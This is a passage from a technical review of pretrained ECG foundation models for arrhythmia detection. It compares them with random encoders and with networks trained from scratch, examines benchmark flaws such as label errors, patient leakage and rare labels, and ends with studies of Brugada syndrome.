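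The spacing of the beats is harder to recover, because ten evenly spaced beats and ten unevenly spaced beats both give a total of 9. Deeper layers cover longer stretches of the ECG and can respond to spacing, but with random weights they do so only by chance. By this reasoning, an untrained encoder should do well on fast and slow rhythms and badly on irregular ones.

Berger and colleagues' simpler guess is that the clinically relevant signal is so obvious that random filters don't distort it, but they leave the question to future work.

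### Five pretrained encoders and a random one

The researchers compared five pretrained encoders with a randomly initialized ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers. MERL, KED and D-BETA had learned from ECG signals and their reports, while CLOCS and HeartLang had learned from the signal alone. HeartLang turns an ECG into a sequence of tokens and learns to predict hidden ones. All five were pretrained on MIMIC-IV-ECG, including CLOCS, which the researchers retrained on it, so differences in pretraining data cannot explain the results.

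They froze every encoder and fitted a separate logistic regression for each label, using the validation set to choose among 16 combinations of settings. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled the test set 1,000 times. The table gives the macro-AUROC on PTB-XL's 12 rhythm labels, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Encoder | Learned from | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.499 (0.474–0.526) | 0.776 (0.749–0.804) | 0.787 (0.737–0.833) |
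| HeartLang | Signal | 0.569 (0.505–0.630) | 0.731 (0.679–0.785) | 0.854 (0.827–0.879) |
| CLOCS | Signal | 0.708 (0.689–0.728) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) | 0.810 (0.762–0.854) |
| MERL | Reports | 0.746 (0.708–0.778) | 0.878 (0.847–0.905) | 0.903 (0.870–0.933) |
| KED | Reports | 0.810 (0.789–0.831) | 0.940 (0.926–0.952) | 0.959 (0.948–0.969) |
| D-BETA | Reports | 0.834 (0.812–0.854) | 0.956 (0.941–0.968) | 0.968 (0.956–0.978) |

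With 1% of the labels (about 168 recordings), the random encoder did no better than guessing. With 10%, the same embeddings scored 0.776, so they did contain information about rhythm, but 1% of the labels was too few to train the probe to use it. D-BETA scored higher with 1% of the labels than the random encoder did with all of them, though the two intervals overlap slightly.

The signal-only models gained much less. With all the labels, CLOCS scored only 0.023 higher than the random encoder. When Berger and colleagues dropped the rhythms with fewer than ten test cases, the random encoder scored slightly higher than CLOCS (0.802 versus 0.798). HeartLang scored above the random encoder with 1% and 100% of the labels but below it with 10%.

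The paper's most quoted finding, that an encoder with random weights matches the best pretrained encoder on many tasks, holds for structural heart disease but not for arrhythmias. The next table shows this, giving the highest score among the five pretrained encoders in each setting.

| Test labels | Random, 1% | Best pretrained, 1% | Random, 100% | Best pretrained, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, rhythm | 0.499 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.968 |
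| CPSC2018, rhythm and waveform | 0.630 | 0.926 | 0.850 | 0.958 |
| CSN, rhythm and waveform | 0.603 | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.947 |
| PTB-XL, waveform shape | 0.542 | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.853 |
| PTB-XL, five broad groups | 0.770 | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.909 |
| EchoNext, structural disease | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.773 | 0.791 |

AUROC also understates the random encoder's weakness on individual rhythms. For atrial fibrillation, the random encoder had an AUROC of 0.858 and D-BETA had 0.984, but their AUPRCs were 0.384 and 0.955. For first-degree heart block on CPSC2018, the gap was wide even in AUROC, with 0.774 for the random encoder and 0.993 for D-BETA.

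A single random encoder might do unusually well or badly by chance, so Berger and colleagues tested 36 more, combining three sampling rates, two filtering options, three ways of normalising the signal and two types of network. With all the rhythm labels, the ResNet-18 versions averaged 0.81 (standard deviation 0.03) and the transformers averaged 0.68 (standard deviation 0.07). The average random ResNet-18 therefore did as well as pretrained CLOCS. The same pretrained model could look useful or useless depending on which type of random network a paper uses as its baseline.

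### Reports or model design

All three models pretrained with ECG reports beat both signal-only models on rhythm. However, the reports may not be the cause, because each of the five models uses its own network and training recipe. With 1% of the labels, D-BETA led MERL by 0.088, although both had learned from the same collection of reports. MERL led CLOCS, a signal-only model, by only 0.038, and their intervals overlap.

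Other signal-only models do much better than CLOCS and HeartLang. In the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues, linear probes trained on all of PTB-XL's training labels reached 0.969 with ECG-JEPA and 0.951 with ST-MEM, compared with 0.968 for D-BETA. An encoder can therefore learn to represent rhythm very well without being trained on reports.

The evidence that reports help is weaker with very few labels, when reports would matter most. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ECG-FM, which also learned from signals alone, scored 0.815 with 1% of the rhythm labels, close to KED's 0.810. However, the two studies trained their probes differently, and ECG-FM's pretraining data included PTB-XL recordings.

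Lewis and colleagues, at Apple and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to isolating the effect of supervision. They trained the network behind MS-ECG-FM five more times, each time on a single type of report. For atrial fibrillation, the type hardly mattered, with AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.985. For sinus arrhythmia, in which the normal heartbeat speeds up and slows down, it mattered a great deal:

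| Reports used in pretraining | AUROC for sinus arrhythmia |
|---|---|
| None (random encoder) | 0.582 |
| Heart ultrasound | 0.740 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.750 |
| Hospital discharge | 0.787 |
| ECG, written by machine | 0.898 |
| ECG, written or reviewed by a cardiologist | 0.941 |

A likely reason the X-ray version did much worse is that ECG reports mention irregular sinus rhythm and X-ray reports do not. Atrial fibrillation often accompanies an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, which X-ray reports do describe, and this may be how the X-ray version learned to detect it. The number of reports doesn't explain the difference, because MIMIC-IV has more chest X-ray reports (about 715,000) than cardiologists' ECG reports (about 491,000).

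Design choices also affected the scores in the same experiment. On 98 labels covering many heart conditions, the version trained only on machine-written ECG reports averaged 0.928. MELP, D-BETA and MERL, which used the same kind of reports from the same database, averaged 0.912, 0.903 and 0.888. Lewis and colleagues attribute their higher score to their network, their training recipe, a stronger language model for the reports, and the decision not to normalise the signal.

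A decisive test would be to train one network twice on the same ECGs, once with reports and once without, and compare the two versions on rhythm with 1% of the labels. Neither Berger and colleagues nor Lewis and colleagues did this. Their results support the narrower conclusion that ECG reports help an encoder learn the rhythms the reports mention, and that a poor design can cancel much of this advantage.

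### A stronger random encoder

Lewis and colleagues also tested a random encoder, the MS-ECG-FM network with untrained weights. On PTB-XL's rhythm labels, it scored 0.700 with 1% of the labels, 0.846 with 10% and 0.873 with all of them. Berger and colleagues' random encoder scored 0.499, 0.776 and 0.787 at the same label fractions.

Both studies tested two released models, D-BETA and MERL, whose scores help to explain the gap. With all the labels, D-BETA scored 0.968 in both studies, and MERL scored 0.903 in one and 0.901 in the other. Differences in probe training therefore had almost no effect when all the labels were used, and the 0.086 gap between the random encoders must come mainly from the encoders themselves. With 1% of the labels, D-BETA and MERL each scored about 0.05 to 0.06 higher in the study by Lewis and colleagues. The probes or the choice of training recordings may account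 for a similar amount of the random encoder's 0.2 advantage, but probably not for most of it.

MS-ECG-FM processes an ECG very differently from ResNet-18. Several convolutional layers first turn each half-second of each lead into a token. A transformer then relates the 240 tokens to one another, and the embedding is their average. Keeping the leads separate and using many filters on each half-second may preserve more of the signal than ResNet-18 does. Lewis and colleagues did not investigate why their random encoder scored so well, but the transformer alone is unlikely to be the reason, since random transformers did worse than random ResNets in the 36-encoder experiment.

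Results for individual rhythms fit the earlier reasoning about beat counts and beat spacing. The table covers the five rhythms that Lewis and colleagues group as arrhythmias, each with at least ten test cases.

| Rhythm | Test cases | Random ResNet-18 | D-BETA | Random MS-ECG-FM network | MS-ECG-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sinus rhythm | 82 | 0.864 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Slow sinus rhythm | 64 | 0.791 | 0.933 | 0.935 | 0.967 |
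| Atrial fibrillation | 152 | 0.858 | 0.984 | 0.932 | 0.987 |
| Other rhythms from above the ventricles | 14 | 0.862 | 0.910 | 0.848 | 0.954 |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 77 | 0.644 | 0.950 | 0.582 | 0.944 |

The MS-ECG-FM network could already detect fast sinus rhythm before any training, and pretraining added only 0.018. Pretraining added 0.362 for sinus arrhythmia, in which the beats look normal and only their spacing changes. Sinus arrhythmia accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average gain over the five rhythms, but it is usually harmless. The gain of 0.055 for atrial fibrillation matters more clinically.

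Pretraining on several types of report gave MS-ECG-FM little advantage over other pretrained models on arrhythmias. It averaged 0.969 on the five rhythms, which was not significantly different from ECGFounder (0.964), MELP (0.960) or D-BETA (0.955). MERL averaged clearly less, at 0.902, and the random encoder averaged 0.855. MS-ECG-FM gained more on other conditions. Over all 98 labels it averaged 0.936, compared with 0.915 for ECGFounder, and on structural heart disease it scored 0.834, compared with 0.792.

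### Training a network from scratch

A pretrained encoder that outperforms an untrained one has learned something, but a hospital might do just as well by training a network on its own labels. Al-Masud and colleagues tested this possibility with S4, a network of 2.2 million weights that they trained from scratch on each dataset. S4 is far smaller than most of the pretrained models and processes 2.5 seconds of ECG at a time.

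After fine-tuning, ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC often beat S4 at reading adult ECGs. Across 15 sets of adult labels, ECG-JEPA ranked above S4 on eight, below it on two and level on the rest. ECGFounder ranked above it on seven and below on two, while ECG-CPC ranked above it on eight and never below. The other five models had mixed or worse results. MERL, for example, ranked above S4 on two sets and below it on ten.

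The differences were small for common rhythms because S4 already did well. On CPSC2018, it detected atrial fibrillation with an AUROC of 0.985, and the best pretrained model reached 0.995. The gap was larger for premature atrial beats, where S4 scored 0.890 and ECG-JEPA scored 0.950, even though ECG-JEPA's pretraining data did not include CPSC2018. But two other pretrained models, ST-MEM and MERL, scored lower than S4 on these beats, at 0.835 and 0.828.

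The measured benefit of pretraining also depends on which supervised network is used for comparison. Al-Masud and colleagues trained Net1D, the network inside ECGFounder, from scratch. On the Georgia collection, Net1D scored 0.884 and the pretrained ECGFounder scored 0.920, a gain of 0.036. The supervised network S4 scored 0.903 on the same data, so ECGFounder's gain over S4 was 0.017. Many papers compare a pretrained model only with its own network trained from scratch, and can therefore attribute to pretraining an improvement that a better network would also provide.

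Pretrained models did worse against S4 when their encoders were frozen. In slides on the benchmark, Al-Masud and colleagues state that no pretrained model with a frozen encoder beats S4. This is a fair summary of the overall rankings, where ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA at best tied with S4 on adult ECGs. On PTB-XL's rhythm labels, however, ECG-JEPA (0.969) and ECGFounder (0.961) with linear probes both ranked above S4 (0.956). ECGFounder was trained on recorded rhythm diagnoses, so ECG-JEPA's result is better evidence of what unlabelled ECGs can provide.

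Dataset size also seems to matter. The next table lists the adult datasets by size. PTB is an older German collection, CPSC-Extra comes from the same competition as CPSC2018, Chapman and Ningbo are the two parts of CSN, and SPH comes from a hospital in Shandong, China.

| Dataset | ECGs | S4 from scratch | ECG-CPC, fine-tuned | ECG-JEPA, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | 549 | 0.654 | 0.702 | 0.665 |
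| CPSC-Extra | 3,441 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| CPSC2018 | 6,867 | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Georgia | 10,286 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.920 |
| Chapman | 10,646 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| PTB-XL, all labels | 21,799 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.928 |
| SPH | 25,770 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.967 |
| Ningbo | 34,808 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| CODE-15 | 345,109 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.984 |

The frozen ECG-JEPA encoder scored higher than S4 on the four smallest datasets and lower on the five largest. ECG-CPC is built from the same type of layers as S4, and its advantage over S4 shrank from almost 0.05 on the two smallest datasets to nothing on CODE-15. The datasets also differ in their labels and patients, so size may not be the only cause, and the scores on PTB are very uncertain. Still, this pattern would be expected if pretraining mainly makes up for missing labels. Frozen encoders do not beat S4 overall, but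 that result comes mostly from datasets far larger than a hospital with few labels would have.

### Whether frozen tests understate a model's value

These tests are arguably unfair to frozen encoders, because training adjusts all of S4's weights but only a few thousand in a probe. On rhythm classification, ECG-FM scored well below S4 with a linear probe and slightly above it after fine-tuning. Berger and colleagues used only linear probes, so fine-tuning might also have improved the results for CLOCS and HeartLang.

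The objection holds for models like ECG-FM, but not for every pretrained model. KED and MERL scored 0.888 and 0.912 on rhythm after fine-tuning, still well below S4. Fine-tuning also requires a different baseline, because fine-tuning a random encoder is the same as training a network from scratch. A fine-tuned model therefore has to beat the same network trained from scratch, and preferably S4 too. Al-Masud and colleagues, whose benchmark includes both frozen and fine-tuned tests, consider frozen tests the less biased measure of what an encoder has learned.

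A frozen test can also understate how good the embeddings are. With all of PTB-XL's training labels, KED's linear rhythm score was 0.666 in the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues and 0.959 in the experiment by Berger and colleagues. Al-Masud and colleagues trained a single linear layer at one fixed learning rate. Berger and colleagues fitted each label separately until the fit stopped improving, tried several settings, and could rescale every number in the embedding to the same range. Rescaling can make a large difference because a probe trained at a fixed learning rate may barely use numbers that vary little, even if they are informative. The studies may also have given KED different lengths of ECG, so the difference in probes may not explain the whole gap.

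KED's frozen score of 0.959 is higher than its fine-tuned score in the other study and about equal to S4's 0.956, so part of the apparent weakness of frozen encoders may come from how researchers train the probe. For a hospital with few labels, training the probe carefully takes little computation. So does testing a random encoder with the same probe, and a small network such as S4 trained from scratch, on the same labelled ECGs. If either baseline detects a rhythm as well as the pretrained encoder does, the hospital has no reason to use the pretrained encoder for that rhythm.

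## Errors and weak statistics in the public benchmarks

Published comparisons of ECG encoders often depend on AUROC differences of a few thousandths. A difference that small can come from a rare label, a programming error, patients who appear in both the training and test data, or labeling mistakes. Each of these problems has affected the public datasets for testing arrhythmia detection.

### What 28 papers reported

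Berger and colleagues searched six machine-learning conferences for papers on ECG pretraining published between 2019 and 2025. They found 11 and added 17 more that those papers cited. The survey therefore covers machine-learning research better than it covers cardiology journals.

| Practice | Papers (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Tested on PTB-XL, CPSC2018 or CSN | 25 (89%) |
| Used macro-AUROC as the main result | 25 (89%) |
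| Gave no confidence intervals for the main results | 12 (43%) |
| Gave no results for individual labels | 10 (36%) |
| Reported AUPRC | 7 (25%) |

Four papers, including those that introduced MERL, MELP and HeartLang, reported neither confidence intervals nor results for individual labels. Readers therefore cannot tell which rhythms a model detects well, or whether its lead over another model could be due to chance.

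Berger and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC and AUPRC for every label, with confidence intervals. To compare two models, they advise scoring both on the same randomly redrawn test sets. Two models tend to do poorly on the same ECGs, so the difference between their scores varies less than either score. A real difference can therefore exist even when the two intervals overlap. Lewis and colleagues redrew patients instead of single ECGs, because ECGs from the same person are not independent. They used 2,000 redraws and called a difference significant if zero lay outside the middle 95% of the differences.

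### How a rare label changes a ranking

PTB-XL has 19 "form" labels, which describe the shape of the waveform and include premature beats. Four of them have fewer than ten positive cases in the test set. One ECG has premature beats of unspecified type, three have non-specific ST elevation (a raised line after the QRS complex), three have a T-wave abnormality and six have high QRS voltage. Berger and colleagues calculated the macro-AUROC with and without these four labels:

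| Encoder | All 19 form labels | Without the four rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| KED | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| D-BETA | 0.845 | 0.855 |

MERL drops from first place to third. The confidence intervals of all three encoders overlap in both columns, so neither order is firm.

Most of MERL's original advantage came from the three ECGs with ST elevation. MERL had an AUROC of 0.921 on that label and KED had 0.585, a difference of 0.336. Each label contributes 1/19 of the average, so this one added 0.336/19 = 0.018 to MERL's average relative to KED's. That is nine times MERL's final lead of 0.002.

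A single recording could also have reversed the order. The form test set has roughly 900 ECGs, and only one is positive for unspecified premature beats, so the AUROC for this label is the share of the other ECGs that score below that one. MERL's AUROC of 0.761 means that about 215 ECGs scored above it. A lead of 0.002 in the average over 19 labels would disappear if this label's AUROC fell by 0.002 × 19 = 0.038, which would happen if the positive ECG ranked about 35 places lower.

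Confidence intervals do not always show this instability. KED's interval for unspecified premature beats is narrow, from 0.956 to 0.977, but the test set has only one positive ECG for that label. Resampling the test set can only repeat that ECG, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about how KED would score a different patient. The instability is visible for ST elevation, which has three positive cases and an interval from 0.295 to 0.936. Dropping labels with so few positive cases from the average is safer than relying on their intervals.

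The ranking on PTB-XL's rhythm labels is more stable. Five of the 12 labels have fewer than ten test cases: atrial flutter (7); bigeminy, in which every second beat is premature (8); trigeminy, in which every third beat is premature (2); and two labels for fast rhythms from above the ventricles (3 and 2). Without these five, D-BETA's macro-AUROC falls from 0.968 to 0.958 and KED's from 0.959 to 0.949, so D-BETA stays ahead. But PTB-XL has too few cases of those five rhythms to show how well either model detects them. For example, D-BETA's AUPRC for flutter was 0.582, with an interval from 0.241 to 0.883.

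CSN is larger but also has very few ECGs for some labels. Berger and colleagues' training and test sets each had only one ECG with ventricular bigeminy. They left out third-degree heart block because fewer than three ECGs had that label.

### Three labels in the wrong columns

Lewis and colleagues found an error in the files and code that most earlier work had used for another set of PTB-XL labels, the 23 diagnostic subclasses. Three labels were in a different order in the training file than in the validation and test files: heart block (AVB), enlargement of the right atrium (RAO/RAE), and non-specific ischaemia (ISC), a sign of poor blood supply to the heart. The evaluation program read the columns by position, so it could train a classifier on one of these conditions and score it on another. Lewis and colleagues fixed this by having the program look up each label by name.

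The next table compares the original macro-AUROCs on the 23 subclasses with those from the corrected program, using all the training labels. It also includes results from Berger and colleagues' own evaluation.

| Encoder | Original paper | Lewis and colleagues, corrected | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| D-BETA | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.899 |
| MELP | 0.875 | 0.926 | – |

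Lewis and colleagues attribute the general improvement to the correction, but they did not publish scores from their own program with and without it. A rough calculation supports them for D-BETA. Its average AUROC over 23 labels rose by 0.050, so if three labels caused the whole rise, they gained about 0.050 × 23/3 = 0.38 each on average. In Berger and colleagues' results, D-BETA's AUROCs for these three labels average 0.94. Subtracting 0.38 leaves 0.56, which is close to guessing (0.5), as expected for a classifier scored on the wrong condition.

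The rhythm labels did not have the error, and D-BETA's score on them barely changed, from 0.967 to 0.968 in the re-run. MERL's rhythm score rose from 0.883 to 0.901, so other differences between the two evaluations probably explain part of its larger gain on the subclasses. The corrected subclass scores put MERL ahead of D-BETA, reversing their original order.

Heart block is the only arrhythmia among the three labels. Readers could not tell from papers that reported only an average over the 23 subclasses that a model with good scores on other subclasses performed close to chance on heart block.

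Berger and colleagues found a different fault when they rebuilt their experiments on a second computer. The download command suggested by PhysioNet, the website that hosts the datasets, can skip files without warning if a connection fails. As a result, their computers had different incomplete copies of PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN. They corrected their results, but their conclusions did not change. They also released a program that checks for missing files.

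Even researchers who have complete copies of the same dataset can end up with different test sets. Berger and colleagues used 31,898 ECGs from CSN after removing those with unknown diagnostic codes, while Lewis and colleagues used 23,026. Two papers can therefore report scores on "CSN" for quite different groups of ECGs.

### Heartbeats from the same patient

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches a model during its development. In MIT-BIH, this usually happens when beats from the same patient are in both the training and test sets. Patients contributed more than 2,000 beats each on average, and beats from one heart look much alike. If all the beats are shuffled before they are split, most test beats have near-copies in the training set. The network can then learn what one patient's premature beats look like without learning to recognise them in anyone else.

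The standard remedy is a split by recording that de Chazal and colleagues designed. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) lists its 22 training and 22 test recordings, which exclude four recordings from patients with pacemakers. One small flaw is that recordings 201 and 202 come from the same man, but one is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

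Rare beats remain hard to recognise when the training and test recordings come from different patients. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on the 22 test recordings. Their own system, a language model with tools for measuring ECGs, found 32% of the premature beats that start above the ventricles. A classifier based on measured features found 14%, and a convolutional network found 9%. None of the three found more than 9% of fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular impulse overlap. Nearly all fusion beats come from two recordings, number 208 in the training half and number 213 in the test half, so a network has to learn them mostly from one person and recognise them in another.

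Overall accuracy can hide such failures. In *TransECG-SSL*, Ayyub, Haider and colleagues (2026) calculated that a program that labels every beat normal would be right 85.2% of the time on their MIT-BIH test set, but its balanced accuracy, the share of beats correctly identified in each class, averaged across the five classes, would be only 20%. The *DeepArrhythmia* system had an overall F1 of 0.95 on separate patients but labelled 1,173 of 1,833 premature beats from above the ventricles as normal.

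Many studies still put data from the same patients in both the training and test sets. Ayyub and colleagues cite reviews that found this more often than splits that keep patients separate, and *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* reports that it often pushes scores close to 100%. A near-perfect result on MIT-BIH is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how it divided the patients.

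Researchers cannot be sure of keeping patients separate between training and test sets in CSN, because the public release has no patient identifiers. Berger and colleagues split it by recording. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a condition in which an extra pathway connects the atria and ventricles, treated every CSN recording as a separate patient. It ruled out near-duplicates among the positive cases, but acknowledges that the check could miss two ECGs taken from one person years apart, because they may not look alike.

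### Patients the model has already trained on

Overlap between patients can also matter when the recordings are far apart in time. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, studied classifiers trained with labels on four datasets, including MIMIC-IV-ECG and the Harvard-Emory database. For each dataset they took these steps:

1. They divided each patient's records into earlier and later ones.
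2. They trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients.
3. For every patient, they compared the roughly 100 models that had trained on that person's earlier records with the 100 or so that had not, using the later records.

Training on a patient's earlier records shifted later predictions towards the patient's previous health. The shift was small on average but exceeded 70 percentage points for some records. In the Harvard-Emory database, Knolle and colleagues still detected the shift in ECGs taken more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. As a check, they divided the 200 models at random and found no significant difference for any record.

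When models had trained on a patient's records, their sensitivity and specificity were too high if the patient's health had not changed. If the patient had developed a new condition, sensitivity was lower than in models that had never trained on that patient's records. By the same reasoning, a model would be more likely to miss new atrial fibrillation in a patient whose training ECGs were all normal. Splitting a dataset by recording probably puts more unchanged patients than newly ill ones in the test set, so patient overlap should usually inflate the scores.

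Self-supervised pretraining adds a less obvious form of overlap. *PACE-ECG* (2026), which tested a pretrained encoder on patients who had had a heart attack, trained and tested its classifiers on separate patients. But the encoder had been pretrained on all of MIMIC-IV-ECG, so it had already processed ECGs from every test patient in that database. The study discloses this overlap and also tests on patients from Boston and Atlanta outside the pretraining data. Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by pretraining on 720,102 of the roughly 800,000 MIMIC-IV ECGs and keeping the rest for validation and testing. They left MERL, D-BETA and MELP out of their comparison on MIMIC-IV because those models had been pretrained on all of it.

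According to the datasets Berger and colleagues list, at least 15 of the 28 surveyed methods were pretrained on a public dataset that also supplied their test ECGs, though some may have excluded the test recordings from pretraining. Unlabelled overlap should do less harm than labelled overlap because the encoder has no diagnoses to memorise, but none of these studies measured the effect of this overlap by pretraining the same encoder with and without the test patients.

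Target data can also influence which saved version of an encoder, or checkpoint, researchers choose. Lewis and colleagues point out that the MERL and MELP teams chose theirs by testing how well each checkpoint classified the target datasets' validation ECGs from written descriptions. The teams did not use the test ECGs, but their choice depended on labelled ECGs from the same hospitals. So although MELP reached an AUROC of 0.854 on PTB-XL's rhythm labels with no training labels, PTB-XL labels did influence the choice of checkpoint.

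Lewis and colleagues chose their own checkpoint using only MIMIC-IV ECGs, with a measure called RankMe:

RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the kth singular value of a table of embeddings, divided by the sum of all the singular values. A singular value measures how strongly the embeddings extend in one independent direction. RankMe is 4 if the embeddings extend equally in four directions and no others, and 1 if they extend in only one. A low value is a sign that the encoder gives similar embeddings to very different ECGs. The measure needs no labels, so a hospital could use it. Lewis and colleagues did not report how much the choice of checkpoint had raised the scores of MERL or MELP.

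### Wrong and uncertain labels

All these scores treat the recorded label as correct, but PTB-XL does not show how often cardiologists disagree about its ECGs. Zhou and colleagues note that up to two cardiologists annotated each recording. The two did not work independently, so their agreement would overstate how often separate readers reach the same diagnosis.

*ECG-Image-Database* (2024) describes PTB-XL+, an extension of PTB-XL that adds the output of two commercial ECG programs, from the University of Glasgow and GE Healthcare. Comparing this output with the original labels could identify ECGs that need another reading, but it could not show which label is right. A model tested against a program's output is scored on how well it agrees with that program, even where the program is wrong.

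The rhythm labels in CSN look doubtful. The part that Berger and colleagues used has 3,336 ECGs labelled atrial flutter and 1,413 labelled atrial fibrillation, whereas in PTB-XL fibrillation is about 20 times as common as flutter. D-BETA's AUPRC for fibrillation was 0.955 on PTB-XL and 0.983 on CPSC2018, but only 0.527 on CSN, where it was still the best of the six encoders tested. Fibrillation is somewhat rarer in CSN, which lowers AUPRC, but a drop this large would be easier to explain if many ECGs with fibrillation had been labelled as flutter. Berger and colleagues do not discuss the pattern, and cardiologists would have to reread a sample of the ECGs to check whether the labels are wrong.

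Label errors matter less in pretraining than in testing. Lewis and colleagues note that cardiologists often correct machine-written reports. Yet pretraining on machine-written reports gave an average AUROC of 0.895 over 127 labels, compared with 0.897 for reports that cardiologists wrote or reviewed. Many random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of thousands of reports, whereas each mistake in a test set directly changes the score.

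The size of this effect is simple to calculate if the mistakes are unrelated to the appearance of the ECG. Let a be the share of ECGs labelled positive that do not have the rhythm, and b the share labelled negative that do have it. A model with a true AUROC of A will then have, on average, a measured AUROC of:

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

If 10% of the positive labels and 1% of the negative labels are wrong, a perfect model scores an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.945. A model with a true AUROC of 0.98 scores 0.927. Neither could reach 0.95 except by luck, even with a better encoder.

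Real label errors are more common on ambiguous ECGs, which can bias a comparison in either direction. A model that reads these ECGs correctly is penalized where the label is wrong, while the measured AUROC of a model that learned the same errors from machine reports can be higher than its true AUROC.

AUPRC is sensitive to cases that the original reader missed. PTB-XL's test set has 152 ECGs labelled atrial fibrillation. If ten more had the rhythm but not the label, a perfect model would rank all 162 at the top in no particular order. Its AUPRC would be about 152/162, or 0.94, because the ten unlabelled ECGs would count as false alarms.

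For the rarest rhythms, one wrong label is enough to change the ranking of models. Trigeminy has two positive cases in PTB-XL's test set. If one of them were really a normal ECG and a perfect model gave it a score in the middle of the test set, the model's AUROC for trigeminy would be 0.75 and its average AUROC over the 12 rhythm labels would fall by 0.021. That drop is more than twice D-BETA's lead over KED on those labels, which is 0.009.

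## Rare inherited arrhythmias, where labels are scarcest

Some inherited conditions are so rare that a hospital may have only a few dozen confirmed cases. Studies of Brugada syndrome, the most tested of these conditions, disagree about whether pretraining helps, although it should be most useful when cases are this scarce.

### The conditions and their diagnosis

Brugada syndrome can cause dangerous ventricular rhythms and sudden death in people with no visible heart disease. Its diagnostic sign, called the type 1 pattern, appears in leads V1 to V3. The ST segment, which runs from the QRS complex to the T wave, starts at least 0.2 millivolts above the baseline and slopes downwards in a "coved" shape. Patients are usually in normal rhythm during the recording, so a model has to recognise this shape rather than an arrhythmia in progress.

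The pattern also comes and goes, so an ordinary ECG from a confirmed patient may show nothing diagnostic. Fever, alcohol and some medicines can bring it out, according to *A Vision Transformer Model for the Prediction of Fatal Arrhythmic Events*. Doctors who suspect the syndrome may inject ajmaline, a drug that blocks sodium channels, and watch for the pattern. In *Identification of Brugada syndrome based on P-wave features* (Zanchi, Faraci and colleagues, 2023), only 23 of the 79 Brugada patients studied in Lugano, Switzerland, had shown it spontaneously.

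Two other inherited conditions carry a similar risk. In long QT syndrome, faulty ion channels delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. In arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy (ARVC), fat and scar tissue gradually replace the muscle of the right ventricle. *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* puts the prevalence at about 1 in 2,000 for long QT syndrome and 1 in 2,000 to 5,000 for ARVC. Doctors diagnose both by combining the ECG with other evidence, such as genetic tests and heart imaging.

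Brugada syndrome may affect as few as 1 in 5,000 people (Saleh, Hadadi and colleagues, 2026, *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome*). At that rate, a hospital with ECGs from 100,000 patients would expect about 20 cases, and its records might not identify them. Ronan, Tarabanis and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised VICReg pre-training for Brugada ECG detection*, searched 25 years of ECGs from more than 1.2 million patients at NYU Langone Health. The word "Brugada" appeared in the ECG records of 337 patients, but a heart rhythm specialist confirmed the type 1 pattern in only 123.

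### Nine pretrained models, two cohorts

Zanchi, Monachino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Do ECG Foundation Models Transfer to Rare Cardiac Diseases?*. They compared nine public ECG foundation models on two cohorts, using linear probes, full fine-tuning and training from scratch. The Swiss cohort, BrSwiss, has 294 patients, 87 of them with Brugada syndrome. HUCA, from a hospital in Asturias, Spain, has 363 people, 76 with the syndrome.

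Some large networks failed to learn the task from random weights but learned it after pretraining. The biggest gain in AUROC was 0.411, so that network can have scored no more than 0.589 without pretraining. Compact networks that already learned well from the labelled ECGs did not improve significantly. On the full Swiss cohort, the best fine-tuned model was ECG-CPC, with an AUROC of 0.962. The same design trained from random weights reached 0.932, the best result without pretraining (p = 0.091 for the difference).

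With 3% of the Swiss data, pretraining raised the AUROC significantly, by 0.055, but this gain did not recur on HUCA with a training set of matching size. Models trained on one cohort and tested on the other without retraining all performed near chance, and the pretrained ones did no better than the rest.

Zanchi and colleagues conclude that the benefit of pretraining is "mechanical rather than semantic". Pretrained weights give a network a starting point that lets training progress, but on this view they contain no transferable knowledge of the disease, such as a feature that responds to a coved ST segment. Such knowledge should also have improved results for the compact networks, with few labels, and at a second hospital.

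### How far the results support that conclusion

The gain of 0.030 on the Swiss cohort is too uncertain to rule out a useful effect. If the p-value came from a test based on the normal distribution, the standard error is about 0.018 and the 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.065. Within that interval, pretraining could do anything from slight harm to removing nearly all of the remaining error.

The 3% experiment may have tested a shortage of signal from each patient rather than a shortage of patients. *Enhancing rare cardiac disease classification with GAN-augmented supervised and self-supervised learning*, an earlier abstract from the same group (Zanchi, Conte and Faraci, 2026), describes a Brugada dataset with the same 87 cases and 207 controls. It contains 23,390 four-second segments, or about 320 seconds per person. One ten-second ECG from each person would be 3% of that, and would roughly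 match HUCA, which has one short recording per person. If the researchers chose 3% for this reason, the training set still included most or all of the patients, with less signal from each. If 3% refers to patients instead, the training set had about nine people, two or three of them with the syndrome, and the result would depend heavily on who they were.

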